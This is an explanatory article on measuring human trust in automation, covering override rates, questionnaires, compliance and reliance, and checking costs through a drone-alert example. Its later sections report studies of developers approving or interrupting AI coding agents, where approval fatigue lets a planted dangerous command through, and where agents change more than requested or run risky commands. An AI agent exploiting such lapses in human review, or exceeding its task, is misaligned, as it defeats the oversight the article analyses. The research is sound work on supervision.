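# Measuring human trust in autonomous systems: operator behaviour, questionnaires and reliability figures

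## What trust means here and what is counted as evidence of it

Trust in automation is a subject of engineering psychology, the field that studies how people work with machines. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the field's methods, dates the first serious experiments to the 1980s. Since then researchers have studied pilots, drivers, baggage screeners and people who supervise drones. Too much trust and too little can both cause problems. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, compares the two cases.

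Organisations that buy or approve autonomous systems ask testers to show that operators trust the systems. Testers usually report measures such as how often operators override the system, how quickly they respond, how they score it on a questionnaire, or how many hours it runs between failures. These measures vary widely in how directly they reflect what the operator thinks or feels, and the hours between failures do not measure the operator at all.

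### Trust, trustworthiness and dependence

Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, possibly a machine, to help achieve their goals under "uncertainty and vulnerability". An operator who can check every output without effort doesn't need to trust the machine, and neither does one who loses nothing when it errs. A demonstration with nothing at stake therefore reveals little about trust, even if it goes well.

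Calling trust an attitude also settles a dispute over its definition. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for defence testers, put the number of published definitions of trust in technology above a hundred. Lee and See find that authors disagree over whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. To separate the four, they use an ordering from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is then the attitude, and using the machine is the behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A definition of trust as behaviour would class that pilot as distrustful.

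Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. It is how far the system deserves trust for a given task. Razin and Alexander stress that it shifts with the operator's goals, the environment and the level of risk, so a system has no single level of trustworthiness. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, also includes people in the definition: a system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job and avoids undesirable actions when people use it correctly, and that its intended operators will dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that demands sudden, decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom fails the second condition, however well its software drives. Perceived trustworthiness lies between the system and the attitude of trust. It is the operator's own judgement, which may be wrong, of what the system can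 do, how it works and what it is for.

In an invented example to illustrate the terms for behaviour, a drone system screens 1,000 scenes, 100 of which contain a vehicle. The system flags 90 of these 100 scenes and 90 of the 900 empty ones, so half of its 180 alerts are false. It gives no alert for the other 820 scenes, 10 of which contain a vehicle, so it makes 100 errors in total. An operator may reverse any output.

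An operator shows compliance by acting on one of the 180 alerts, and reliance by leaving the system alone on one of the 820 silent scenes. Dependence covers both. An override is any act that rejects, reverses or takes over what the system is doing, which here means dismissing an alert or marking a vehicle where the system reported none. Other writers use these terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies "reliance" to any adoption of a system's advice. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, describes a "dependency" scale that covers preoccupation with the tool and withdrawal symptoms, which are closer to addiction than to anything an operator does at a console.

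### When trust is the right amount

Calibrated trust matches the system's trustworthiness, overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two properties that a single trust score doesn't show. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the drone system became far worse in fog and the operator's trust dipped only slightly, resolution would be poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the drone's alerts but doubt that no alert means there is nothing to report, or trust the drone by day but not at dusk.

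The Patriot air-defence system shows why a high trust score is not necessarily a good result. In the Iraq war of 2003, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and means to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it. Many other factors contributed. Still, a questionnaire given to those crews beforehand would probably have shown high trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* argues that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgement; one also has to know whether trust changes with the evidence about performance and whether the person's actions fit the risk.

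### Measures of effectiveness and a state of mind

Test plans often list trust among their "measures of effectiveness", a term with a stricter meaning in defence testing. *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010), a memorandum from the US Defense Department's director of operational testing, reserves the term for data on whether people can accomplish a mission with the system in its expected environment. Figures for the system's own parameters are measures of performance. A National Academies glossary makes much the same distinction, and adds that testers may need to combine several measures of performance to produce one measure of effectiveness. For the drone, the share of vehicles that the system flags is a measure of performance, while the share that the crew correctly reports to whoever needs to know is a measure of effectiveness.

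Results from controlled experiments can differ from results in practice. Tate cites systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If so, an acceptance test may not show how operators will behave in normal use.

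Trust matters to effectiveness because it influences what the operator does with the system's outputs, which in turn affects the mission result. Trust itself is neither a mission result nor a system parameter. When a test plan includes a measure of effectiveness for trust, testers can realistically obtain only an indicator, which is something countable that tends to rise or fall as trust does.

Researchers need an indicator because trust is a latent variable, which means that nobody can observe it directly. They have to infer it, as an examiner infers a pupil's knowledge of French from written answers. The inference is only as good as the examiner's understanding of what else could affect the answers, such as luck, cheating or tiredness. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* found thirty ways in which researchers have tried to infer trust in automation. Sixteen ask people about it, nine record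 what people do, and the other five record bodily signals.

Testers can ask operators about trust directly, but the questions interrupt the work if they come during a task and depend on memory if they come afterwards. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established questionnaires after participants had worked with a robot. It acknowledged that the answers may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust, so it interpreted them alongside behaviour. Behaviour logs record every act without interrupting anyone, but trust is only one of the many causes of an act. Self-report and behaviour agree only in part, so the methods need to be combined, as Razin and Alexander recommend.

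### From the system to the operator and back

To say what an indicator indicates, one needs a model of how trust arises and what it leads to. The usual choice comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, who were writing about colleagues and managers. Adapted to machines, it gives this chain:

*system properties → perceived trustworthiness → trust → risk-taking behaviour → outcome → (feedback) perceived trustworthiness*

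The original begins with perceived trustworthiness. Adding the system's actual properties as an earlier step allows the inclusion of error rates and failure counts, which were not relevant to the original.

The drone's operator forms an impression of the system's properties, including its 100 errors in 1,000 scenes, from training, from what colleagues say and from watching it work. That impression, together with the operator's general readiness to trust, produces a level of trust. Mayer and colleagues call this general readiness propensity and expect it to matter most before the person has any information about the particular trustee. Measuring propensity in place of trust can mislead. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation, and so would be expected to be less careful, detected 53.4 per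 cent of automation failures in one condition, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

Mayer and colleagues hold that a person compares their level of trust, *T*, with the level of risk they perceive in the situation, *R*, and takes the risk only when *T* > *R*. The operator is exposed to risk only when they act on their trust, by sending a patrol in response to an alert or by moving on from a silent scene without looking.

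Based on 1994 experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray proposed instead that operators hand a task to the automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. On either account, an operator's behaviour shows only whether trust was above or below a threshold. A tester who sees an operator accept one alert learns that trust was high enough on that occasion, but not by how much. Trust can also rise or fall a long way without crossing the threshold, which may be one reason why reliance doesn't always change when reported trust does.

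At this threshold, factors other than trust can also explain an operator's behaviour. An overloaded operator may accept outputs because there is no time to do anything else, and people rely more on themselves when the stakes rise, whatever they think of the machine. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial decisions, treats reliance as a consequence of trust, but also of task difficulty, confidence and the demands of the context. It makes no prediction about which interface would produce more reliance, because a chat interface may save effort while making the evidence behind an answer harder to inspect. Mayer and colleagues had already noted that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he doesn't trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, the log of an operator ordered to accept every alert will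 look like perfect trust, even if the operator doesn't trust the system.

An operator and a system can reach the same answer independently, so agreement in the log is not always evidence that the operator relied on the system. To exclude these cases, some researchers ask for the person's own judgement first and then count only the cases in which the system's recommendation differed from it.

A good outcome improves the operator's impression of the system and a bad one damages it, so trust at the end of a test differs from trust at the start. But operators can learn only from outcomes they discover. Anyone who checks a false alert about an empty field will usually see the error, whereas a missed vehicle may never be noticed. Outcomes are also a poor measure of trust, because they depend on both the operator's choice and the system's reliability. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* allows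 one exception, for tightly controlled experiments in which the automation is always right, so team performance depends largely on whether the person follows it.

Mayer and colleagues also concluded that risk-taking must be measured by actual behaviour rather than stated willingness. More monitoring indicates less risk-taking, so testers should score it in reverse. They regarded trust itself as the hardest part of the model to measure, requiring a survey or similar method that assesses a person's willingness to be vulnerable.

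### What the operator is judging

Researchers use three sets of terms for the parts of perceived trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See adapt these to machines as performance, process and purpose. Razin and Alexander describe capability-based, structural and affective trust, which correspond to these parts.

Ability, performance and capability-based trust all concern whether the system can do the job, which for the drone operator means finding vehicles. Integrity in a person is adherence to principles that the other party accepts. For machines, Lee and See replace integrity with process, meaning whether the system's algorithms suit the situation and the operator can understand them. The drone operator might ask whether the system recognises vehicles or merely reacts to hot rectangles. Structural trust, the expectation that the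 system will keep to norms, laws and ethics, is closer to integrity in a person. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts. Because a machine has no goodwill, Lee and See replace benevolence with purpose, meaning whether the operator is using the system for what its designers intended. Razin and Alexander's affective trust is the expectation that the system supports the particular goal the operator has entrusted to it.

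The first dimension matches well, but the other two match only loosely. For example, an algorithm that suits its task perfectly but breaks the law would satisfy process but fail structural trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* acknowledges that Mayer's model fits least well here, since people may not credit some machines with integrity or benevolence at all.

The dimensions matter in practice because almost everything testers count concerns performance. Lee and See cite research which found that trust between people is more volatile when it rests on a single basis than when it rests on several. Two groups of drone operators could comply with a system at the same rate, one because it has been right lately and the other because they also understand how it works. A run of errors might affect the two groups quite differently, and testers could not have predicted this from a log of their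 overrides.

### Where each measure falls

The table shows where the usual measures fall on the chain. The last column gives the alternative explanation a tester would have to rule out before treating the figure as evidence of trust. The System Usability Scale is a short standard questionnaire about how easy a system is to use.

| Measure | What is counted | Link or dimension | Main rival explanation |
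|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Outputs that the operator rejects, reverses or takes over | Risk-taking behaviour, scored in reverse | The operator spotted a real error |
| Queries | Requests for source data, confirmation or reasons | Risk-taking behaviour, scored in reverse; sometimes process | Checking is cheap, or the operator has time to spare |
| Operator's decision time | Seconds from a recommendation to a decision on it | Risk-taking behaviour; short times suggest trust | Easy or hard cases |
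| Operator's reaction time | Seconds from an event to the operator's response | Risk-taking behaviour; long times suggest trust | Fatigue or distraction |
| System's response time | Seconds from input to output | System properties (performance) | Computing or network load |
| Trust questionnaires | Ratings of statements about the system | Trust and perceived trustworthiness; dimensions depend on the items | Wording, memory, general disposition |
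| System Usability Scale | Ratings of ten statements about use | Perception of the interface, beside the chain | A pleasant interface on a poor system |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless cases that trigger an alert, as a share of all harmless cases | System properties (performance) | Operators don't notice false alarms, or forgive them |
| Mean time between failures | Operating time divided by number of failures | System properties (performance) | Operators never see the failures, or see only the worst |

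Trust tends to shorten decision time but lengthen reaction time. Someone who trusts a recommendation tends to decide quickly because they feel little need to weigh alternatives. Someone who trusts the automation to handle events has often stopped watching for them, and so reacts slowly when one occurs. A "mean operator response time" therefore can't support a conclusion about trust unless it is clear which time was measured, and an average of the two would be misleading. Even for reaction time alone, *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the evidence as mixed.

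The false-alarm rate, the mean time between failures and the system's own response time are measured without observing a person. The drone system would make the same 100 errors in the same 1,000 scenes if it had no operator, or one who never trusted it. Such figures do not change with trust, so they cannot measure it. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, reasonably places reliability under measures of suitability, which describe how well an item can be supported in service.

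Reliability influences trust through what the operator perceives. Razin and Alexander report that users do not come to trust a system whose reliability is below a threshold, which lies between 70 and 85 per cent depending on the task. Trust also depends on which part of the system's performance the operator sees. In the drone example, the system is right on 900 of 1,000 scenes but on only 90 of its 180 alerts, so an operator who sees little besides the alerts is working with a machine that is wrong half the time. Reliability can also fail to influence trust at all. Razin and Alexander describe simulated emergencies in which people followed robots out of buildings even though they had watched those robots make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death in a real emergency.

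## Override rates

Testers often look at the override rate first because the system's log usually contains it already. They assume that people interfere with systems they distrust, and infer that people trust a system if they rarely interfere with it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* supports the assumption and treats intervention, in which a person takes control from the automation, as the opposite of reliance. The inference is much less secure, because people may hold back or step in for reasons that have little to do with trust.

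### Constructing the rate

To calculate an override rate, testers divide the number of overrides by the number of opportunities to override. They have to choose what counts as an override and as an opportunity.

The numerator of an override rate can combine very different acts, such as rejecting an output, correcting it, or taking over the task for a while. Dismissing an alert takes a second, but a takeover can last an hour and replace hundreds of decisions that the system would have made. A total that counts each act as one override is hard to interpret, so testers should report each type separately.

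Testers also need to check that every act counted as an override opposes something the system did. In a master's project, *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, Qasemzadeh (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of an exam registration website. The first version only checked their entries, the second suggested a set of exams, and the third chose the exams itself. Among the 160 people who began the task, those using the second and third versions made fewer interventions, but the count included every edit to a field. In the first version, people had to edit fields to do the task, and there was no system decision to override. People using the other two versions may therefore have made fewer interventions only because they had less to fill in.

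For the denominator, consider again the drone system that screens 1,000 scenes. Operator A reverses 87 of its outputs:

| System output | Scenes | A reverses | A lets stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| Missed vehicles | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct silences | 810 | 7 | 803 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87 | 913 |

A overrides 8.7 per cent of all outputs, but 40 per cent of alerts (72 of 180). If the scenes take ten hours to screen, A makes 8.7 overrides an hour, and that rate would double if the scenes arrived twice as fast. All these figures are correct, but comparing two systems or test sites makes sense only if both use the same denominator.

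It is more informative to separate overriding an alert from stepping in when there is none. A accepts 108 of the 180 alerts and leaves the system alone in 805 of the 820 silent scenes:

*compliance = 108 / 180 = 60 per cent*

*reliance = 805 / 820 = 98.2 per cent*

A rejects two alerts in five, but the overall override rate is only 8.7 per cent because silent scenes, where A rarely overrides, outnumber alerts by more than four to one. Separate compliance and reliance rates can also help testers locate a problem, since false alarms and misses tend to affect them differently. The high reliance figure doesn't show whether A studied those 805 scenes or never looked at them.

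An autopilot or a plant controller runs continuously and produces no separate outputs to count. Researchers then usually measure the share of time under automation:

*share of time under automation = time with the automation engaged / time for which it was available*

Testers need the number of takeovers as well as the share of time the system was in control, because the share does not show how often the operator stepped in. Over an hour, the share is 75 per cent whether the operator takes over once for 15 minutes or fifteen times for a minute each. The single long takeover might be a response to one fault, while fifteen short ones suggest that something kept bothering the operator.

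Averages also lose the order of events. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that researchers often average a series of decisions, so that four acts of compliance and one refusal become a "trust rate" of 0.8. The rate is the same whether the refusal came first, before the operator knew the system, or last, just after the system had failed, when the operator may have stopped trusting it altogether.

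### The same rate with opposite results

Operator B also makes 87 overrides in the same 1,000 scenes. But only 9 of B's overrides fall on errors, and the other 78 fall on outputs that were correct. For a system that gives yes-or-no answers, reversing an error always produces a correct answer and reversing a correct answer always produces an error, so:

*final accuracy = system accuracy + (errors reversed − correct outputs reversed) / all outputs*

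The system alone is right in 90 per cent of scenes. Operator A overrides 68 wrong outputs and 19 correct ones, which raises accuracy to 94.9 per cent. Operator B's overrides lower it to 83.1 per cent, so the mission would go better if B never overrode the system.

The two operators have the same override rate, but A reverses 68 per cent of the system's errors and about 2 per cent of its correct outputs, while B reverses 9 per cent of the errors and 8.7 per cent of the correct outputs. B's decision to override therefore has almost no connection with whether the system was right. Both operators would meet a requirement to override no more than 10 per cent of outputs. To tell them apart, testers need to know the correct answer for each scene, which they also need to calculate the indices of appropriate dependence that some researchers use.

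The rate can also change when the operator's behaviour does not. Suppose that a software update halves the false alerts from 90 to 45, and that A still reverses two-thirds of them and the same share of every other kind of output as before. A's overrides then fall from 87 to about 57, and compliance rises from 60 to 69 per cent. A developer could present those figures as evidence that the update had increased the operator's trust, although A treats each kind of output as before. Conversely, when a test moves to more difficult terrain, the system can make more errors, so overrides increase and the operator appears to have lost trust. Testers can detect both cases by comparing reversal rates within each kind of output. A's reversal rate for false alerts, for example, is two-thirds both before and after the update.

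Hospitals face this problem with prescribing software that warns clinicians about allergies, duplicate drugs and interactions. A doctor may override an interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs for years under supervision. Another may dismiss the same warning without reading it. The log records both simply as overrides, so reviewers have to check each patient's record to judge whether the override was appropriate. If most were, a high override rate is evidence of poor warnings, and training doctors to trust the software more would make matters worse. The reviewers' verdicts are less certain than the answers for the drone's scenes, because a patient who came to no harm may have been lucky. Reviewers therefore need to judge each decision on what the doctor knew at the time.

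### Trust set against self-confidence

Overrides can still be related to trust. The classic evidence for a connection comes from the process-control experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), describes four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control while the experimenters introduced faults.

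A fault, whether brief or continuous, affected trust gradually over several trials. An operator who takes over in one trial may therefore be responding to something that happened several trials earlier, and a tester who looks only at the moment of the override could miss the cause.

Lee then tested whether trust and self-confidence together could predict when people used the three automatic controllers. He used a time-series model, which predicts a quantity from the way it and other quantities have changed over time. A simplified equation of this type would be:

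*use now = a × previous use + b × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + error*

The individual bias represents a person's standing preference for manual or automatic control. Lee's full model, which includes these biases, explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use, depending on the controller. Another experiment replicated the result with different faults and showed that the biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it.

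These results are strong, but the percentages describe what trust, self-confidence and bias explain together, so they don't show how well testers could infer trust from use. Two plant operators might both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10, while one rates their own skill at 8 and runs the plant by hand, and the other rates theirs at 4 and leaves the controller on. The first would look less trusting in an override log, though both trust the controller equally. For the same reason, a course in manual control could increase overrides without reducing trust. Testers who want to interpret an override rate should at least ask operators how well they think they could do the task themselves.

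According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Lee and Moray proposed that operators are biased towards manual control but reluctant to switch between manual and automatic modes. If so, operators who intervene distrust the automation enough to overcome that reluctance.

This reluctance makes an operator's current mode depend on their history. Suppose an operator rates their self-confidence at 6 and changes modes only when trust and self-confidence differ by more than 2 points. They start with the automation on and trust at 8. A fault reduces trust to 5, but they leave the automation on. Another reduces it to 3, and they take over. As the controller recovers, trust returns to 5, then 7, but they continue by hand until it exceeds 8. The operator therefore used the automation at a trust rating of 5 while trust was falling, but manual control at the same rating while it was recovering. The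 share of time under automation would overstate their trust during the decline and understate it during the recovery. The drone's operator probably has less of this inertia, because they make a new decision at each alert instead of staying in a mode.

In studies published in 2019 and 2020, Tenhundfeld and colleagues had drivers supervise an automated parking system and take over when they chose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that the degree to which drivers intervened was associated with their distrust of the system. Parking suits this kind of measurement because each manoeuvre has a clear beginning and end, so testers can calculate interventions per manoeuvre. The driver is also vulnerable, as the definition of trust requires, because the car might hit something.

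But an association across drivers doesn't show why a particular driver stepped in. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that an intervention may follow an external event or a change in the person's own state. A driver may brake because a pedestrian has appeared, or because the car is turning later than they would. Once they have braked, nobody can observe whether the car would have parked safely. Testers can check the drone's scenes afterwards and label every override right or wrong, but for an interrupted manoeuvre they have to estimate what would have happened, perhaps in a simulator. The same difficulty affects the reports that companies file when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car.

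### Workload, risk, authority and cost

Workload can raise or lower the override rate. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that intervention is more feasible when workload is low, so the same operator may override more on a quiet shift than on a busy one. If testers vary the workload and the override rate changes while reported trust does not, workload is a more likely explanation than trust.

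Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, build such outside influences into an equation. In simplified notation, it is:

*intervention = C × trust + H × environment*

The researchers estimate the constants C and H from data. In the study, 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors before the robots' fuel ran out. Supervisors could narrow the robots' formation, which improved detection, or widen it, which covered more ground. A supervisor who adjusts the formation may doubt the robots or may see that fuel is low. To infer trust from interventions, testers would have to know the state of the environment and how strongly it affects that supervisor, and an override log alone contains neither.

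Risk affects override rates less predictably than laboratory work suggests, and people do not always rely more on themselves when the stakes rise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents, which are programs built on large language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before they act. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

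Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, which could produce this difference. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers and don't show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness. Given the association, though, it is unsafe to assume that operators will check more closely in service just because more is at stake.

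An override rate can indicate trust only if the operator has the authority to override. An order to accept every alert removes that authority entirely, and requiring a supervisor's signature for each rejection could have a similar effect. Other procedures inflate the count, such as a rule requiring manual control in bad weather, which adds takeovers that the operator did not choose. Testers can exclude these only if the log records the reason for each override.

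Overriding also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to override. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents that work with users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompts didn't give users enough information to judge. For example, a request to run a short script looks routine, but approval covers whatever code the script contains. A user who approves such a request may have no opinion about whether the agent deserves trust.

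Override rates can also fall when users have a less disruptive alternative. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes an interface that lets people question a coding agent about its work. One participant valued being able to "ask about the current state more clearly, without having to stop it". If testers add such a feature between two trials, users will ask questions in some cases where they would previously have interrupted the agent. The override rate will then fall even if every user is as doubtful as before.

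### How users of AI agents approve and interrupt

Coding agents now provide override data from everyday work on a scale that laboratory studies can't match. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much freedom users give its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, that share exceeds 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions. But the summary also puts the interruption rate at 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions and roughly 9 per cent for experienced users. Wu and colleagues also describe both automatic approval and interruptions as increasing with experience.

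Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, which suggests more trust in the agent, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests less. This is probably because they have changed how they supervise it. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once automatic approval is on, interruption is the main way left to stop the agent. Compliance and reliance can therefore move in opposite directions while trust stays the same, and a tester who recorded only one of them could confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

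In The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual shift towards automatic approval as a sign that trust accumulates. It adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the shift may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. There may also be a selection effect, because people who came to distrust the agent in their first weeks probably stopped using it and would then be missing from the group with 750 sessions.

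In later figures from the company, the rate depends heavily on what the agent asks users to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so an "override rate" for this product could be 3 per cent or 39 per cent. Users see a plan before the work begins, when changes are easy to make, and it describes the agent's intentions in terms they can assess. Rejecting a plan may also be a normal way of refining it. The 97 per cent figure also covers only the requests that users see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and many users have created rules that approve certain commands in advance. The users who give the agent the most freedom therefore contribute the fewest decisions to the approval rate.

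An approval rate of 97 per cent could reflect well-founded trust, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people would reject a harmful request. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

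Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had little to lose, because they worked in a special environment and not on their own projects. Low stakes might explain why so few people caught the command at all, but they don't readily explain why the catch rate fell as the session went on, since the stakes presumably stayed the same. Most of these testers had probably stopped reading. Growing trust is not a good explanation, because fifty harmless requests may be a reason to expect another harmless one, but not to approve a command that is plainly dangerous.

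Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and advise designers not to treat it as a stable preference. They also want systems to distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. An override log could record the same distinction, since a user who refuses one command may still be content with everything else the agent is doing.

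Fatigue within a session is easier to demonstrate than a change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The remaining reviews contained only comments. The choice of numerator matters because requests for changes halved, while approvals grew by about half.

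Approvals may have risen because reviewers learned, correctly, that the agents were good, because they stopped paying attention, or because they were too busy to argue. Yu and colleagues favour inattention combined with a growing workload, mainly because comments per review fell by 22 per cent, and fell most among the people whose approvals rose. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it appears, because reviewers write many of their comments to point out problems and would also write fewer if the code had fewer problems. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

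Their comparisons exclude some explanations. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' submissions hardly changed. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, whereas approval should follow the date if the agents were improving. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Rising approval alone could reflect better calibration or worse supervision, and researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers let through to tell which.

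The reasons people give for intervening also suggest that overrides do not always indicate distrust. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than they requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many of these interventions are more like giving directions than withdrawing trust. For example, a developer may interrupt an agent they consider highly capable because the original instructions were vague.

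Care in one part of the work does not carry over to another, either. About half of the developers in the survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. Testers who measure how often people reject an agent's code therefore learn little about how closely the same people examine the commands it asks to run.

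The survey also suggests that the choice of participants can influence the result more than the choice of task. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Average differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in the answers, and average differences between activities only 2.1 per cent. Most of the variation came from neither source. If override rates vary in a similar way, the average from a test with six operators will depend heavily on which six took part. Testers who want to know whether a new version of a system changes operators' behaviour would do better to give both versions to the same operators, in an order that varies between operators, than to compare two small groups.

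## Query frequency and response times

An override log records what operators decided but not how they reached the decision. Two drone operators may accept the same alert, one immediately and the other after replaying the video for a minute. Testers try to capture this difference by counting queries and timing responses.

"Query frequency" can mean how often the operator asks the system for source data, reasons or confirmation, or how often the system asks the operator for help or permission. Trust may influence the operator's queries, but the system's queries depend mainly on how its designers set it up, so nobody can interpret a count that combines the two.

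### When the operator asks the system

Most research on operators' queries concerns verification, or checking that an output is correct. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats verification as a sign of distrust. An operator who expects the system to be right has little reason to check its output.

Operators query a system for different reasons. An operator who opens the video behind an alert is checking whether the alert is right. An operator who asks why the system flagged a certain shape may be checking too, or may want to understand how the system works. A request for the vehicle's coordinates probably means that the operator has already accepted the alert and is planning a patrol. Testers therefore need to log the type of each query.

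Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on how people respond to unreliable alarms, scores checking by sorting the responses to alerts into three groups. The operator can accept an alert without looking at the evidence (blind compliance), dismiss it without looking (blind non-compliance), or look first (cross-checking). Suppose a drone operator, C, accepts 63 of the 180 alerts unseen, dismisses 27 unseen and checks the other 90 against the video:

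*blind compliance = 63 / 180 = 35 per cent*

*blind non-compliance = 27 / 180 = 15 per cent*

*cross-checking = 90 / 180 = 50 per cent*

Testers should make the same calculations separately for silent scenes. C might check half the alerts but hardly any of the 820 silent scenes, and an overall rate would mostly reflect the silent ones.

This scoring shows a weakness in the ordinary compliance rate. If C checked every alert and the video always showed the truth, C would accept the 90 correct alerts and reject the 90 false ones. Compliance would be 50 per cent, the share of alerts that were correct, whether or not C trusted the system. Schuler warns of a similar problem in studies that record agreement with a system but not checking. Compliance is better evidence of trust when testers calculate it only from alerts that the operator did not check.

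### What a check costs

An operator with live video next to each alert may look at the video every time, while one who would have to send a second drone may never check. Experimenters often attach a penalty to checking so that participants have to decide whether it is worthwhile. In a 2012 experiment cited in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Pak and colleagues imposed a 30-second penalty for each check.

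The price also determines how much checking is sensible. Schuler uses a rule from Yang, which assumes that a check always reveals the truth. In simplified form, let *p* be the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), *L* the difference in value between a right response and a wrong one, and *C* the cost of a check. Then:

*checking beats blind acceptance when (1 − p) × L > C*

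*checking beats blind dismissal when p × L > C*

Suppose that *L* is 10 points and each check deducts 2 points. Half of the drone's alerts are correct, so both products are 5, and the operator should check every alert. The system is wrong in only 10 of the 820 silent scenes, so checking one gains about 0.12 points on average and isn't worthwhile. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore check all 180 alerts and none of the silent scenes. If an update made 90 per cent of alerts correct, a check would gain only 1 point, and the operator should accept alerts without checking them. If better software then reduced the deduction to half a point, the operator should start checking alerts again, although the system would be as trustworthy as before.

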